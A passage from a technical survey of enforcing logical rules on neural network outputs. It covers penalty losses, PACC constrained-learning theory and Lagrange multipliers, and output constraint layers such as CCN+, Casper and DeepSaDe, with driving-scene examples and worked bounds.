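The first step holds because risk is never negative, the second because fᵨ minimises the sum, and the third because risk never exceeds 1. Dividing by ρ gives the lemma

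V(fᵨ) ≤ 1/ρ + u

The price is a possible rise in error. Comparing fᵨ with f₀ in the same way gives

R(fᵨ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞))

The last term is the bias that the penalty can introduce, and it can appear even when the rule is true. Suppose the class has only two models and the data contain one scene. The first model puts 60% on the correct output, 30% on an allowed but wrong one, and 10% on a forbidden one. The second puts 55% on the correct output and 45% on the allowed but wrong one. Their risks are 0.40 and 0.45. For any ρ above ½, the second model has the lower penalised sum, so training picks the less accurate model. Just above ½, the added error of 0.05 equals the limit. Wang and colleagues use a two-model example of this kind to prove that the limit cannot be improved in general.

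Now suppose that some model in the class never breaks the rule, so u = 0, and that the most accurate model breaks it 2% of the time:

| ρ | Limit on violation rate | Limit on added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 2% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |

Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 1% requires ρ = 100, but the limit on added error is then 2, which is vacuous because no error can exceed 1. At ρ = 10, the lemma limits the violation rate to 10% and the added error to 0.2. This 10% limit is weaker than what we already know, because the unpenalised model f₀ has a violation rate of 2% and a penalty can't raise it. A model with more violations than f₀ and no less error would not minimise the sum of error and penalty.

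The lemma improves on 2% only when ρ is above 50, which is where the limit on added error passes 1. The same happens with other numbers. If we know V(f∞) exactly and set u equal to it, the lemma is useful only when 1/ρ + V(f∞) < V(f₀), which rearranges to ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)) > 1. So whenever the lemma guarantees fewer violations than f₀ has, the limit on added error is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

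Both limits are pessimistic because they allow for the rule to raise a model's error from 0 to 100%. Let f∞ be the most accurate of the models with the lowest violation rate, and let g = R(f∞) − R(f₀) be the actual increase in error. The same comparisons then give V(fᵨ) ≤ V(f∞) + g/ρ and R(fᵨ) ≤ R(f₀) + g. If some model never breaks the rule and its error is only one percentage point above the lowest possible, ρ = 1 keeps the violation rate to at most 1% and adds at most one point of error. A penalty therefore works well when the class contains a model that never breaks the rule and is nearly as accurate as f₀. An engineer can only estimate g, for instance by training one model with no penalty and another with a very large one, then comparing their errors.

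### From the ideal model to the trained one

Real training minimises averages over samples: the error on n labelled inputs plus ρ times the violation on m unlabelled ones. Wang and colleagues describe Balcan and Blum's pruning as the limit of an infinite ρ. They show that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class H at once,

V(f) ≤ V̂(f) + Radₘ(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Radₘ(H) is the factor graph complexity for a single factor, with one random sign for every output of every input. The earlier Rademacher bound had a factor of 2 in front of its complexity term. That factor disappears here because, once scores are converted into probabilities, moving the vector of scores by some distance changes the probability of any one output by at most 0.35 times that distance. The complexity term shrinks further when the rule allows a fixed number of outputs. For example, it is 36% as large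 when the rule allows nine of 16 outputs.

For the trained model f̂ᵨ this gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

V(f̂ᵨ) ≤ τ, where τ = 1/ρ + u + Radₘ(H) + 2√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

After training, we don't need the 1/ρ, because we can measure V̂(f̂ᵨ) on the unlabelled sample and put it into the previous bound, which holds for every model in the class. For a deep network, however, Radₘ(H) can be too large for either bound to be informative.

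The main theorem bounds the risk of the trained model. With probability at least 1 − 6δ,

R(f̂ᵨ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)) + Radₙ(H(τ)) + ρ·Radₘ(H(τ)) + 2√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + 2ρ√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The first term is the lowest risk any model in the class can reach, and the second is the bias. The two complexity terms measure how closely the trained model can fit chance patterns in the labelled and unlabelled samples. They use H(τ) because the trained model almost certainly has a violation rate of at most τ. The last two terms are sampling error and do not depend on the class.

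The rule helps only by making Radₙ(H(τ)) smaller than Radₙ(H). Every term multiplied by ρ loosens the bound. With 10,000 labelled inputs and 95% confidence, the labelled sampling term is 0.033. The unlabelled sampling term is multiplied by ρ, so bringing it down to 0.033 takes ρ² times as many unlabelled inputs, which is a million at ρ = 10 and a hundred million at ρ = 100.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the violation itself. In practice engineers minimise the semantic loss, which is never smaller than the violation, so a low semantic loss still keeps V̂ low. But the model that minimises the semantic loss need not minimise the violation.

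### Ten classes with one excluded

Wang and colleagues calculate the saving for logistic regression, a linear model that gives class j the score wⱼᵀx. The inputs have length at most 1, and the squared lengths of the c weight vectors sum to at most 1. The rule excludes the same class on every input. Without the rule, the complexity is at most √(c/n). Among models with a low enough violation rate, it is at most

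½·( √(c/n) + √((c − s)/n) )

where s is the squared length of the average input plus the variance of each feature, and cannot exceed 1. For ten classes and s = 1, the bound falls by a factor of ½(1 + √0.9) = 0.974, a reduction of 2.6%. About 5% more labelled data would do as much. The calculation compares two upper bounds, so the true complexity could fall by more or by less.

Wang and colleagues count a violation rate as low enough if it is below 1/(c + 2), where c is the number of classes. For ten classes, this threshold is 8.3%, but it should be slightly lower. Their proof assumes that the exponentials of the ten scores sum to at most 12, while ten equal weight vectors can bring the sum to 13.7. With this corrected, the argument works for violation rates below 7.3%.

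The weights in this class of models are so small that every model puts at least 3.7% of its probability on the excluded class, so no penalty can bring the violation rate down to 1%. Keeping τ below 7.3% leaves 3.6 percentage points for 1/ρ, so ρ must be at least 28, even with unlimited unlabelled data. With 100 labelled examples, the rule reduces the complexity term by at most 0.008. At ρ = 28, the bias cancels that reduction once the most accurate model's violation rate is 0.03 percentage points above the minimum. In this example, the theorem almost always gives a worse guarantee with the penalty than without it.

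### Violations on new data

Measured results are much better than the theory in some cases and no better in others. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find shortest paths on a grid of 16 points, with the rule that the output must be a connected path between two given points. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that obeyed the rule from 7% to 70%. The share of completely correct paths rose from 6% to 29%, although accuracy on single labels fell by almost three points. On a second task, ranking four types of sushi by a person's taste, the share of valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%.

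These are large improvements, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. The path test set had 320 examples, so Hoeffding's bound puts the true violation rate at no more than 37% with 95% confidence, assuming nobody used it to choose the model.

Xu and colleagues also report a large gain in accuracy from unlabelled data. With only 100 labels, adding a semantic loss for "exactly one digit is true" raised a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 78% to 98%. Little of this gain seems to depend on the logic, since a penalty on indecision that contains no rule reached 96%. With all the labels available, the semantic loss made no real difference, because the network already fitted the training data almost perfectly and the training labels all obey the rule.

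Giunchiglia and colleagues tried the same three fuzzy losses on ROAD-R, with weights of 1, 10 and 100, and none of the losses reduced violations significantly. The lemma doesn't apply to this experiment because the fuzzy loss is not V(f), the detector's own loss can exceed 1, training may stop far from the minimum, and violations were counted after thresholding. If it did apply, a weight of 100 would bring the violation rate to within one percentage point of the lowest attainable.

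The scale of the penalty may matter too. Stoian and colleagues later averaged the penalty over all 243 rules instead of summing it. If a detector completely breaks two rules in every box, its average penalty is 2/243, which adds only 0.08 to the loss even with their weight of 10. Their version improved detection mainly when labels were scarce. With a fifth of the labels, the Gödel loss raised the detection score from 26.8 to 30.8 out of 100. With all the labels, it lowered the score by 1.2, while the Łukasiewicz loss raised it by 1.0. They used the same videos to choose the best point in training and to report the score, so differences of about one point are weak evidence.

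Recent work has added little evidence on penalties. Bortolotti and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false labels. When the formula matched the reference rule, the semantic loss raised the average F1 by at most 0.02, except on Sudoku, where the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) found, using handwritten digits, that a penalised network can obey a rule without learning the intended concept.

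*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) provides the most useful new test bed, a generator of artificial tasks. It can vary how restrictive the rules are while guaranteeing that every training example obeys them. At three levels of difficulty, plain networks trained without a penalty broke the rules on 10.5%, 8.7% and 4.0% of outputs. A network that predicts the labels one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier labels, broke them on 1.1%, 0.4% and 0.0%, even though it learned the rules only from the examples. Buleshnyi and colleagues have not yet tested penalty losses on these tasks, so we don't know whether a penalty would do as well as a more flexible network.

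All of the above applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. *Position* (2026) reports that purely neural solvers for problems with hard constraints keep violating those constraints on inputs from a different distribution, even with more computation at test time. It calls for benchmark results to include violation rates alongside accuracy.

Flinkow and colleagues extend the penalty to inputs outside the sample. Their example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously near. The engineer specifies a range for each sensor reading, and each training step searches those ranges for the input where the network breaks the rule most badly, then penalises the violation at that input. The search is approximate, so finding no violation does not prove that there is none. The penalty also no longer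 estimates V(f), because the worst input in the range may almost never occur in flight.

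## Training with the rule as a constraint

An engineer usually knows what violation rate is acceptable, but not which penalty weight would achieve it. Constrained training starts from the limit instead. It looks for the most accurate model among those that keep the violation within a stated limit c:

minimise R(f) over all f in H, subject to V(f) ≤ c

A model that meets the limit is feasible. Let P\* be the lowest risk of any feasible model.

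### Average and pointwise limits

The condition V(f) ≤ c limits violations only on average over all inputs, so it doesn't control where they occur. If night scenes make up 1% of the data, a driving network could break the rule in every night scene and still meet a limit of 1%.

A pointwise limit applies to each input separately. Let v(f, x) be the probability that a probabilistic model f assigns to outputs outside C(x) on input x. The pointwise limit requires v(f, x) ≤ c almost everywhere, meaning with probability one over inputs x drawn from the data distribution.

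At a threshold of 0.5, a network's answer can violate "pedestrian implies person" only where v(f, x) is at least 0.25. A pointwise limit of 0.2 therefore guarantees that the thresholded answers satisfy the rule on almost every input, while an average limit of 0.2 allows violations on up to 80% of inputs.

### PACC learnability

Training has to use sample averages in place of R(f) and V(f). Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, defined what it means for this to work. A class is PACC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size that suffices for every data distribution. With that many samples, the learner must return a model f that has the following properties with probability at least 1 − δ:

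- R(f) ≤ P\* + ε
- V(f) ≤ c + ε, if the limit is an average one
- v(f, x) ≤ c for all x outside a set of probability at most ε, if the limit is pointwise

Their main theorem states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is learnable without constraints. The learner minimises the average error on the sample subject to the limits on the sample, and the number of samples it needs is

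n = C·(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Ordinary learning needs a number of the same order, so in this theory a rule does not make learning harder.

With ε = 0.01 and d = 10⁶, roughly what Snyder and Vishwanath estimated for their nine-layer network, the formula gives ten billion samples, multiplied by C. Ten billion frames is more than ten years of continuous video at 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are far from independent. The confidence level hardly matters, since δ = 0.05 adds only 3 to the million from d.

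The ε² dependence overestimates the number of samples needed to bound the violation rate under a pointwise limit. The fitted model satisfies the limit on every sampled input, so the counting argument for error-free lookup tables applies. The requirement then grows roughly as d/ε, which is still hundreds of millions of samples.

The guarantee is also weaker than the limit that training imposed. Training required v(f, x) ≤ c on every sampled input, but the theorem allows v(f, x) to exceed c on new inputs with total probability up to ε. At ε = 0.01, this could include every night scene, if night scenes make up at most 1% of inputs.

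### When the sample rules out the best model

The proof that R(f) ≤ P\* + ε has a gap for average limits. It compares the fitted model with the best feasible model, which only works if the best feasible model also meets the limits on the sample. This always holds under a pointwise limit, because a model that satisfies the rule with probability one satisfies it on every sampled input. It may not hold under an average limit, because if the best feasible model's violation rate is exactly c, its observed rate will exceed c by chance in roughly half of all samples.

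*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two linear models, one with a risk of 1/16 and the other with a risk of 1/8. Both satisfy two limits on averages, but the better model's averages exactly equal the limits. On a sample, these averages differ from the limits by the same random amount in opposite directions, so the better model always violates one of them. Training therefore returns the worse model with probability one, however large the sample.

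This contradicts the 2020 theorem for average limits but not for pointwise ones. The example relies on both limits using the same random numbers. If each limit had its own independent sample, the better model would remain feasible about a quarter of the time, still far below the 1 − δ that the theorem guarantees.

One remedy is to loosen the limit on the sample violation rate to c + ξ, where ξ slightly exceeds the sampling error. The best feasible model then meets the looser limit with high probability, and the fitted model's true violation rate exceeds c by at most ξ plus the sampling error. Chamon and colleagues point out that tight estimates of ξ are rarely available. The looser limit may also admit models with a risk below P\*, so the achieved risk no longer measures how much the rule reduces accuracy.

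### Multipliers and the duality gap

Even with a suitable limit, gradient training has no direct way to minimise one quantity while holding another below a bound. The standard approach attaches a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the limit and minimises

R(f) + μ·(V(f) − c)

For a fixed μ, this is penalty training with ρ = μ, but constrained training adjusts μ as it goes. Let g(μ) be the lowest value of the sum over all models. A feasible model has V(f) − c ≤ 0, so g(μ) cannot exceed P\*. The dual problem is to find the μ that maximises g(μ).

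Suppose the class has only two models and the limit on the violation rate is 1%:

| Model | Risk | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.10 | 4% |
| f₂ | 0.30 | 0% |

Only f₂ is feasible, so P\* = 0.30. The sum is 0.10 + 0.03μ for f₁ and 0.30 − 0.01μ for f₂. The smaller of the two is largest at μ = 5, where both equal 0.25, so the duality gap is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Because the two models tie at this multiplier, a procedure that finds the best multiplier and then minimises the sum could return f₁, which breaks the rule four times as often as the limit allows.

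Under mild conditions, a convex problem has no such gap, because the class would contain a blend of f₁ and f₂ with a violation rate of at most 1% and a risk of at most 0.25. Neural networks do not form a convex class, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs.

The training algorithm of Chamon and Ribeiro alternates between two steps. It fits the model for the current multiplier, then updates the multiplier with

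μ ← max(0, μ + η·(V̂(f) − c))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model has room to spare. In the two-model example with μ = 1 and η = 10, training selects f₁ for 14 steps, until μ reaches 5.2. It then settles into a cycle of three steps with f₂ and one with f₁. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary step has a one in four chance of getting f₁.

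Averaged over the cycle, the violation rate is exactly 1% and the risk is 0.25. Some methods therefore save several models during training and return a randomised predictor, which picks one of them at random for each new input. The limit holds on average over the random choice. Chamon and Ribeiro include work by Cotter and colleagues on fairness constraints among these methods. A car with such a predictor would run f₁ on a quarter of scenes and might treat the same scene differently on two occasions.

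A rich enough class can reach the same average without choosing between models at random, by using f₁ on a fixed quarter of the inputs and f₂ on the rest. If no single input has positive probability, a theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that this quarter can be chosen so that f₁ contributes exactly a quarter of its risk and violations, and f₂ exactly three quarters of its own. Chamon and colleagues use this to prove that the duality gap is zero for classification, even with non-convex losses, when the class contains every model combined in this way.

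### What near-PACC concedes

A network of fixed size cannot represent every spliced or blended model exactly. Suppose it can approximate each one to within an average distance ν, and that a change in the output changes any loss by at most M times as much. The dual approach then leaves an error in the risk of

ε₀ = (1 + sum of the multipliers)·M·ν

Here the multipliers belong to a version of the problem with slightly tighter limits. A class is near-PACC learnable if the learner can guarantee R(f) ≤ P\* + ε₀ + ε along with the usual limits on violation. More data reduces ε but not ε₀. The ε₀ term affects only accuracy, and the error in the violation rate still shrinks as the sample grows.

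With a multiplier of 5, M = 1 and ν = 0.01, ε₀ is 0.06. Nobody knows ν for a real driving network, and Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that estimates of the multipliers are often too loose to be informative. A larger network has a smaller ν but a higher VC dimension, so it needs more samples. Pointwise limits are even more demanding because the approximation must be within ν on essentially every input.

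The later theorem by Chamon and colleagues guarantees only that at least one of the models that minimise the sum at the final multipliers meets the limits. If several models tie, as f₁ and f₂ do, training may return one that doesn't.

In practice the method can work well. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a pointwise limit on how much the prediction may change when the recorded gender is reversed. Reversing the gender changed the predicted class for about 8% of test cases without the limit and less than 1% with it. Larger multipliers mark the people for whom the limit was harder to meet, and non-white people and people born outside the United States were more common among the fifth with the largest multipliers. To save time, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data instead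 of after a full round of training, a shortcut that their convergence theorem does not cover.

### Separate data for the multipliers

A model can satisfy its constraints on the training data just because it has overfitted. Cotter and colleagues proposed using two independent datasets, one to fit the model for given multipliers and the other to adjust the multipliers.

The union bound explains why this helps. Once the first dataset is fixed, the second can influence the model only through the multipliers. Suppose there is one limit, its multiplier can take 1,000 values, and training always returns the same model for the same multiplier. Training can then produce at most 1,000 models. If the second dataset has 10,000 scenes, the true violation rate exceeds the observed one by at most 0.022 with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has.

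The advantage shrinks as the number of multipliers grows. If each of the 243 rules in ROAD-R has its own multiplier, the added term is 0.29 with 10,000 scenes and 0.029 with a million. A pointwise limit has one multiplier for every sampled input, so the term is 1.86 at any sample size. The counting argument also fails if the network keeps its weights when the multipliers change, because the final model then depends on all the earlier multiplier values as well as the last ones.

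For output rules, an engineer could keep all the labelled scenes for fitting the model and adjust the multipliers on unlabelled footage.

### Everywhere learning

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, study pointwise limits under a stricter definition of PACC learnability, which requires the fitted model's risk to be within ε of P\* in either direction (|R(f) − P\*| ≤ ε). They show that this requirement can fail even in a problem with one parameter.

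Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and let F(t) be the probability that x is at most t. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x almost everywhere. If x can come arbitrarily close to 0, θ cannot be positive, so the best choice is θ = 0 and the optimal value is 1.

A learner with N samples only has to keep θ below the smallest of them, x₁. It therefore sets θ = x₁ and reaches a value of (1 − x₁)², which is too low by 2x₁ − x₁². With probability 1 − δ,

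x₁ ≤ F⁻¹(1 − δ^(1/N))

If x is uniform, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05 give x₁ ≤ 0.003, and the value is off by at most 0.006. If instead F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x), values near 0 are extremely rare. The same 1,000 samples then guarantee only x₁ ≤ 0.147, and the error can reach 0.27. With a million samples, the error can still reach 0.14, and limiting it to 0.01 would take about 5 × 10⁸⁶ samples. Some distributions are even worse, so no sample size works for all of them.

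The violation rate behaves much better. The fitted θ breaks the rule when a new x falls below x₁, which has probability F(x₁). For this probability to exceed v, all N samples must have missed the lowest part of the distribution, a region of probability v. If F is continuous, the chance of that is (1 − v)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−Nv). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

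V(θ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

At 95% confidence, the violation rate is below 3/N, or 0.3% with 1,000 samples. This bound is the same for every continuous F, including the uniform distribution and exp(1 − 1/x).

The two theorems are compatible because they use different definitions. The 2020 definition only requires the risk to be at most P\* + ε. The fitted θ satisfies this because its risk is below P\*, which it achieves by breaking the rule on rare inputs absent from the sample. Under the 2026 definition, this outcome is a failure. Boero and colleagues also prove that the one-sided guarantee holds for pointwise limits whenever sample averages converge uniformly over the class.

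The one-sided result is enough for someone who only needs an upper limit on the violation rate. The two-sided result matters for judging how much the rule reduces accuracy, and in this example it also reflects how bad the rare violations are. With 1,000 samples, the limit on the violation rate is the same under the uniform distribution and exp(1 − 1/x), but θ can exceed x by up to 0.003 under the first and up to 0.147 under the second.

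Boero and colleagues trace the difficulty to the multipliers. Under a pointwise limit, each input's multiplier is the sensitivity of the optimal value to the limit at that input, divided by the probability of drawing the input. Loosening the limit in the example to θ ≤ x + u lowers the optimal value by about 2u. All of that sensitivity comes from x = 0, an input with probability zero, so its multiplier is infinite. If all multipliers are at most γ, the optimal value of the dual problem is learnable with an error of at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the average loss and the average constraint value.

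When the multipliers are too large, training can cap them at γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this amounts to letting the model exceed the limit with a penalty of γ per unit of average excess. The cap makes the optimal value easier to learn but allows some violations. In the example with uniform x, the best θ under a cap is 2/(2 + γ). At γ = 100, the ideal model breaks the rule on 2% of inputs, and more data does not lower that figure. The uncapped model has a violation rate below 0.3% after 1,000 samples. The cap also barely improves the guarantee at that sample size, since γζ is about 4 and the optimal value lies between 0 and 1.

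Boero and colleagues prove a near-PACC guarantee for neural networks. If the multipliers are bounded and training finds the best model that meets the limit on every sampled input, the violation rate is at most the sampling error of violation counts over the whole model class. For a large network, this error is the same kind of complexity term that made the earlier VC bounds vacuous.

Another experiment tested the method on a network that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will solve a coding task. Here the limit applied to the prediction loss on each example, not to a logical rule. Most training examples came from one collection of tasks, MBPP, and far fewer from another, HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, training with the limit raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. Without the limit, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. At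 a loss of 1.5, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 22%, so a limit on loss can hold for almost every example and still permit wrong answers.

### The feasibility error that remains

For average limits, *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) removes the fixed error ε₀ by letting the model class grow with the sample size. Its results apply to kernel models, not trained neural networks. A kernel model predicts a single number from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and reference inputs. With a suitable similarity measure, such models can approximate practically any function.

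The size of a kernel model's weights determines its complexity. Rahimi and colleagues let the maximum size grow with the number of samples n, for instance as n^(1/4), so that the Rademacher complexity is at most proportional to n^(−1/4). With a constant of 1, this bound is 0.1 for 10,000 samples and 0.01 for a hundred million. The class eventually becomes rich enough to close the duality gap, while the sampling error goes to zero. The learner can therefore estimate P\* to any accuracy, even with non-convex losses.

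Finding a single model that meets the limits is harder, as f₁ and f₂ illustrate. As μ passes 5, the slope of g(μ) jumps from 0.03, the amount by which f₁ exceeds the limit, to −0.01, because f₂ is 0.01 below it. Every slope between these two is consistent with the peak at μ = 5, including zero, which a model exactly on the limit would give, but no model in the class gives a slope in between.

Rahimi and colleagues define the closure-realisation gap as the largest distance from any slope that fits the peak to the nearest slope that a minimising model achieves. In the two-model example it is 0.02, because the slope 0.01 lies halfway between the two models. If g has a single slope at its peak, the gap is zero. They prove that, given enough data, one deterministic model then comes as close as desired to meeting the limits and to the lowest feasible risk. If the gap is not zero, the model can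 still miss the limits by up to the size of the gap.

The result needs an additional assumption about how the fitted models behave as the sample grows. The gap depends on the true distribution and the kernel class, so collecting more data does not shrink it. The gap would be zero in a class that contains every spliced model, but such a class is too large to learn from a finite sample.

Rahimi and colleagues also prove that no single sample size works for all distributions in their setting, even without any rule. They therefore use a weaker notion, universal learnability, in which each distribution has its own finite threshold. They argue that earlier guarantees based on multipliers also depend implicitly on the distribution, because they require some model to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin.

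That margin can be very small for a strict rule. In their analysis, the multipliers can be as large as 4M/ξ, where M now bounds the size of the losses and ξ is the margin. If the limit on the violation rate is 1%, the margin is at most 0.01, because a violation rate cannot be negative. With M = 1, the bound on the multipliers is then at least 400. If the limit is zero, there is no margin and the theorem does not apply.

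## Building the rule into the output layer

A constraint layer can map every raw output to an allowed one only if a program can compute C(x) for each input and C(x) contains at least one output. The violation rate V(f) is then zero, regardless of the network's weights or the number of training examples. Because the guarantee holds for each input separately, it also holds when the inputs come from an American city instead of Oxford. It does not cover world rules, because the layer cannot compute C(x) for them.

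### Removing forbidden outputs

The simplest layer deletes the forbidden outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the earlier example, the driving network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 and "person" a probability of 0.6. If the labels are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Combination | Raw | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and person | 0.48 | 0.71 |
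| Pedestrian, not person | 0.32 | 0 |
| Person, not pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The layer sets the forbidden entry to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.68. This raises the probability of "person" from 0.6 to 0.88 and lowers that of "pedestrian" from 0.8 to 0.71.

The system must then output a whole combination of labels, such as the most probable one, because deciding each label separately could break the rule again. For example, if a traffic light must show exactly one of three colours and each has a probability of one third, a threshold of 0.5 would select none of them.

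The divisor 0.68 is the same sum that appears in the semantic loss, so this layer has the same counting problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) computes it with two circuits. One circuit assigns a probability to every combination of labels, using parameters that the network sets for each input. The other returns 1 for an allowed combination and 0 for a forbidden one. Multiplying them gives a single circuit, and computing the divisor takes time proportional to the size of that circuit, which can be very large.

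### Extending labels up a hierarchy

A layer for a hierarchy of classes can avoid counting. Giunchiglia's "coherent" network does this with a constraint layer that extends predictions from lower classes to the classes above them. If "pedestrian" scores 0.8 and "person" 0.6, the layer raises "person" to 0.8, so "person" passes any threshold that "pedestrian" passes.

Training through this layer with an ordinary loss can raise the score of the wrong label. Suppose the image shows a person who is not a pedestrian, and the final "person" score comes from the "pedestrian" score. Raising the "person" score would then make the network more confident that the person is a pedestrian. Giunchiglia therefore changed the loss so that the network learns when to rely on the lower class. The resulting model outperformed the best existing models on 20 public datasets.

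Her coherent-by-construction network extends the method to rules of the form "if these labels are present and those are absent, then add this one". It finds the smallest set of labels that contains the network's predictions and satisfies the rules. This takes time proportional to the number of rules if the rules are stratified, meaning that no label depends on its own absence through a chain of rules. The pair "if not a car, then a truck" and "if not a truck, then a car" is not stratified. If the network predicts neither label, adding either one satisfies both rules. Finding a smallest set for rules that are not stratified can take exponential time.

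A layer that only adds labels cannot correct a prediction that a light is both red and green, and most rules in ROAD-R forbid such pairs of labels. A later version, CCN+, can also lower scores. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes it as a requirement layer for any rule in propositional logic, which combines yes/no statements with "and", "or" and "not".

### Restricting the next token

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but it writes them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Grammar-constrained decoding runs a parser alongside the model. Before each token, the parser works out which tokens can still lead to a complete text that the grammar accepts. After "3 +" in an arithmetic expression, it would permit a digit or an opening bracket but not a closing one. The decoder sets the probability of each token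 the parser rules out to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and chooses from the permitted tokens. Any text the model completes obeys the grammar, but a length limit can cut the text off early.

Wang and colleagues cite an early system of this kind, PICARD, which Scholak and colleagues built in 2021 for translating sentences into formal expressions.

Filtering token by token does not give the same probabilities as removing forbidden outputs as a whole. Suppose the driving network outputs "pedestrian ahead" or "no pedestrian" first, then whether to brake. It assigns a 90% probability to a pedestrian, but only 5% to braking if there is one and 0% if there is none. Token-by-token decoding keeps the pedestrian at 90% and forces the network to brake. Whole-output removal leaves the allowed output with a pedestrian, which has probability 0.045, and the allowed output without one, which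 has probability 0.1, so the pedestrian's probability falls to 31%. If the network decides whether to brake first, token-by-token decoding lowers the pedestrian's probability to 4.5%. All three methods obey the rule, but whole-output removal and brake-first decoding usually output "no pedestrian".

### Casper

Choosing values one at a time can also leave a label with no allowed value. For example, a network might output values for "pedestrian ahead", "vehicle close behind" and "brake" in that order, under the rules "pedestrian ahead implies brake" and "vehicle close behind implies no braking". If it outputs yes for the first two labels, neither yes nor no is allowed for "brake".

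*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids dead ends by preparing the rules in advance. Starting from the last variable, it finds every combination of rules that would leave a variable without an allowed value, and adds a rule to prevent each one. In the example, the added rule would forbid a yes to both "pedestrian ahead" and "vehicle close behind". When the network runs, CASPER goes through the variables in order. It keeps the network's preferred value if the rules allow it, and otherwise takes the allowed value with the highest raw probability.

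To train a network through this step, Konathala and colleagues describe it as a projection, which moves the probabilities to the nearest point where an allowed value has the largest one. In one example, three colours have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second colour is allowed. Casper changes the probabilities to 0.395, 0.405 and 0.2. When several values are allowed, each has its own convex region of acceptable probabilities. The researchers prove that the nearest region always belongs to the allowed value with the highest raw probability, so the projection changes the numbers available for training but not the chosen answer.

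In one experiment, a network had to predict the minimum-weight path across a map from the computer game Warcraft II. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal.

| | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Casper | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

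Semantic probabilistic layers exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on both map sizes.

Nearly 88% of Casper's paths on the larger map are valid but not the cheapest. When Konathala and colleagues added Casper only after training, it found the cheapest path on 78.3% of small maps and 11.5% of large ones. Assuming it left the network's valid paths unchanged, it turned about half of the invalid paths into the cheapest path on small maps, but only about 7% on large maps. Most repairs on the large maps therefore satisfied the rule without finding the cheapest path.

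On a task that adds up handwritten digits, Casper's running time grows slowly as the number of digits increases. Each pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds for two digits and 240 seconds for 1,024, whereas CCN+ and semantic probabilistic layers timed out at 16. But the reported total equals the sum of the reported digits even when some of those digits are wrong. If a network reads each digit with 99.5% accuracy, it reads all 1,024 correctly 0.6% of the time.

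The time needed to prepare the rules can still grow exponentially with the "conflict width", the largest number of earlier variables that the original and added rules tie to any one variable. With yes/no variables, increasing this width from 10 to 20 raises the upper bound on preparation time by a factor of about a thousand.

### Letting a solver set the last weights

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) guarantees the rule through the network's weights instead of an added step. Gradient descent trains every layer except the last. The program then uses the range of each input feature to calculate a range for each input to the last layer. A solver looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule at every point in those ranges while fitting as many training examples as possible. If the rule involves an input feature, such as a household's income, a direct connection copies that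 feature to the last layer. Any further change to the earlier layers cancels the guarantee, so the program saves the network immediately after the solver sets the last layer.

This worked in all five test tasks, but often with less accurate predictions or much slower training. In one task, a network predicted household expenses under two rules, including that total spending must stay below income. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rules obeyed them in 93.5% of cases. DeepSaDe obeyed them in all cases, but its mean squared error was 38.4 instead of 30.5, and training took 28 hours instead of four minutes. In another task, a network had to read four digits whose sum exceeded 10. DeepSaDe read all four digits correctly in 6.6% of sequences, compared with 23.9% for a plain network that obeyed the rule 88% of the time.

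DeepSaDe predicted 11.1% of sushi rankings correctly, compared with 4.1% for a network with a semantic loss strong enough to remove all observed violations.

The guarantee applies only within the chosen input ranges, which Goyal and colleagues suggest taking from the training data. It would then not cover a household with a higher income than any in the sample. Goyal and colleagues also exclude rules about objects that the network must first recognise from pixels, such as "if an object comes in front of the vehicle, stop".

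### Bounding the error after a projection

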